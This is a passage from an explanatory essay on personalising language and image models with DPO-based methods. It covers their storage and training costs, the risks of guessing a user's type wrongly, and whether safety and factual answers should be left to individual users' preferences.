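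Imai and colleagues suggest using the learned variance of $\beta$ to measure how much preferences differ within a dataset. The variance was lower for Anthropic HH than for PRISM and Community Alignment, as they expected. But the mean of $\beta$ was also lower, and scaling down a positive quantity reduces its variance. Comparing the variance across datasets would first require correcting for the mean.

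### Adapting to one person

A single network can provide a personalised policy for each user. Shirali and colleagues describe work by Li, Lipton and Leqi, who use DPO to train a language model together with a second model that turns information about a user into a representation of that user. For images, *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) describes methods that combine DPO with a model that takes both images and text as input. Some of these methods represent a person's taste as an embedding (a list of numbers), and others reason about it in words.

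*Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) first fine-tunes a language model to write precise editing instructions. It then trains that model with a version of DPO that uses a graph of users, so that one person's ratings can inform predictions about another's. Given a picture and a user profile, the language model writes instructions that reflect the user's preferences, and the image model only has to follow them.

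Some systems do not use DPO. ViPer asks new users to comment once on a set of reference images, extracts visual attributes from the comments, and uses these to guide the generator. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* uses a dataset of personal preferences to adjust the prompt.

The number of ratings each user must give depends on how much is already known about users' tastes. If a user's taste resembles one of two known types, five votes may be enough, as in the example above. Learning a user's taste from scratch takes far more, because every feature of an image could matter separately. Using ratings from similar users reduces the number needed, but it is least reliable for people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalisation.

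### What separate models cost

| Approach | Information from raters | Information from users | Stored for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for the average reward | Linked votes or rater types | None | One model |
| Group-robust training with group names | Each rater's group | Their group | One model |
| EM-DPO with separate policies | Several linked votes or three-way choices | Enough to guess their type | One model per type |
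| EM-DPO combined by regret | Several linked votes or three-way choices | None | One model |
| Personalised policy | Linked votes or profiles | A profile or some ratings | One model and a record for each user |

A full network for each user would take too much storage. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100,000 users would need 1.4 petabytes. An embedding of 1,000 numbers for each of those users would take 0.2 gigabytes in total. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes group preference optimisation, which also avoids separate networks by adapting one model to a group from a few examples at the time of use.

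Training time also grows with the number of types. Each DPO run took Chidambaram and colleagues about 15 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors. At that rate, training for four types over five rounds would take about five hours if each policy needed its own run. Combining the policies took roughly an hour to set up and 15 minutes for each of 20 rounds, or about six hours. By contrast, MixDPO took 2 to 10 per cent longer than ordinary DPO.

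More computing power doesn't help groups with too few raters. A group that makes up 1 per cent of 1,500 raters has 15 people, who would supply 480 pairs at 32 each. A separate policy for the group would learn those 15 people's tastes, while EM-DPO with four types would probably merge them into a larger group. Group-robust training would keep the group separate but magnify whatever was peculiar about its 480 votes.

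A user whose type is guessed wrongly can be worse off than under a single shared policy. Suppose users are split 60–40 between two answers, so a shared DPO policy at $\beta=0.1$ nearly always gives the majority's answer. Developers could instead use a separate policy for each type, which always gives the answer that type prefers. If they guess the type correctly for 80 per cent of users in each group, both groups get their preferred answer 80 per cent of the time. The minority then gets its preferred answer much more often than under the shared policy, but the majority gets its own noticeably less often.

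Some errors can also do more harm than others. A chatbot that knows a student's family income can mention the Pell Grant only to students who may qualify. If it doesn't know the income, it should mention the grant, because leaving it out for a student who qualifies is worse than including it for one who doesn't.

Personalisation can't settle decisions about something people must share. Separate models would draw a plaza for the accessibility-first resident and terraces for the comfort-first one, but the city can build only one park. Even a single policy trained with the max-min rule may not help, because the rule applies to expected rewards. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy would draw the plaza about 55 per cent of the time and the terraces otherwise, giving both residents an average reward of 0.63. It would never draw the garden with one ramp, which is the best single design by the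 same rule. Personalised images could still help residents explain what they want, but somebody would have to choose between the designs.

### Should safety and facts be personal too?

The case for personalisation is strongest when a choice affects only the user. Nobody is harmed if one person gets short summaries and another gets long ones. Sorensen and colleagues add that if users can't steer a model away from the outlook it was trained towards, it is of little use to people who don't share that outlook. They also cite research finding that unfairness increases when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, because the same people are then treated badly everywhere.

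Safety is different because a user's model may harm other people. A policy trained only on the votes of raters who saw no danger in the chatbot's reply about the lynching tree might keep making such replies, and the people those replies demean would have had no say in its training. Shirali and colleagues accept that a shared policy may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Sorensen and colleagues want users to customise models within limits, though they acknowledge that choosing which viewpoints to allow is partly subjective.

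Developers can't rely on DPO's penalty to enforce such limits. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer once in a million times and a safe one otherwise, and a user would choose the harmful answer over the safe one three times in four. At $\beta=0.1$, perfect training on her votes multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by 59,049, so she would get it almost 6 per cent of the time. Developers who personalise a model therefore need a separate safeguard, such as removing harmful outputs from the preferred side of each pair and checking the finished model's answers.

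Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers to factual questions from reasonable ones. They count an answer as correct if people can verify it conclusively or an overwhelming majority accepts it. I would rely on verification and not on the majority, because almost everyone can be wrong. A user's preference for a false answer does not justify repeating it. Some factual questions, such as the date of Malaysia's independence, have more than one defensible answer. For that question, a common standard could require the model to explain both dates to every user.

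Somebody has to set a common standard, so the problem of whose preferences count remains. If developers average safety ratings across the whole population, they may miss images that Black, Latinx or South Asian raters usually flag and others usually pass. For serious harms, it makes sense to let an objection from any affected group trigger a review, even if most raters see no problem. That rule would be too cautious for choosing benches or the length of a summary, where a mistake does little harm and users can ask for something else.
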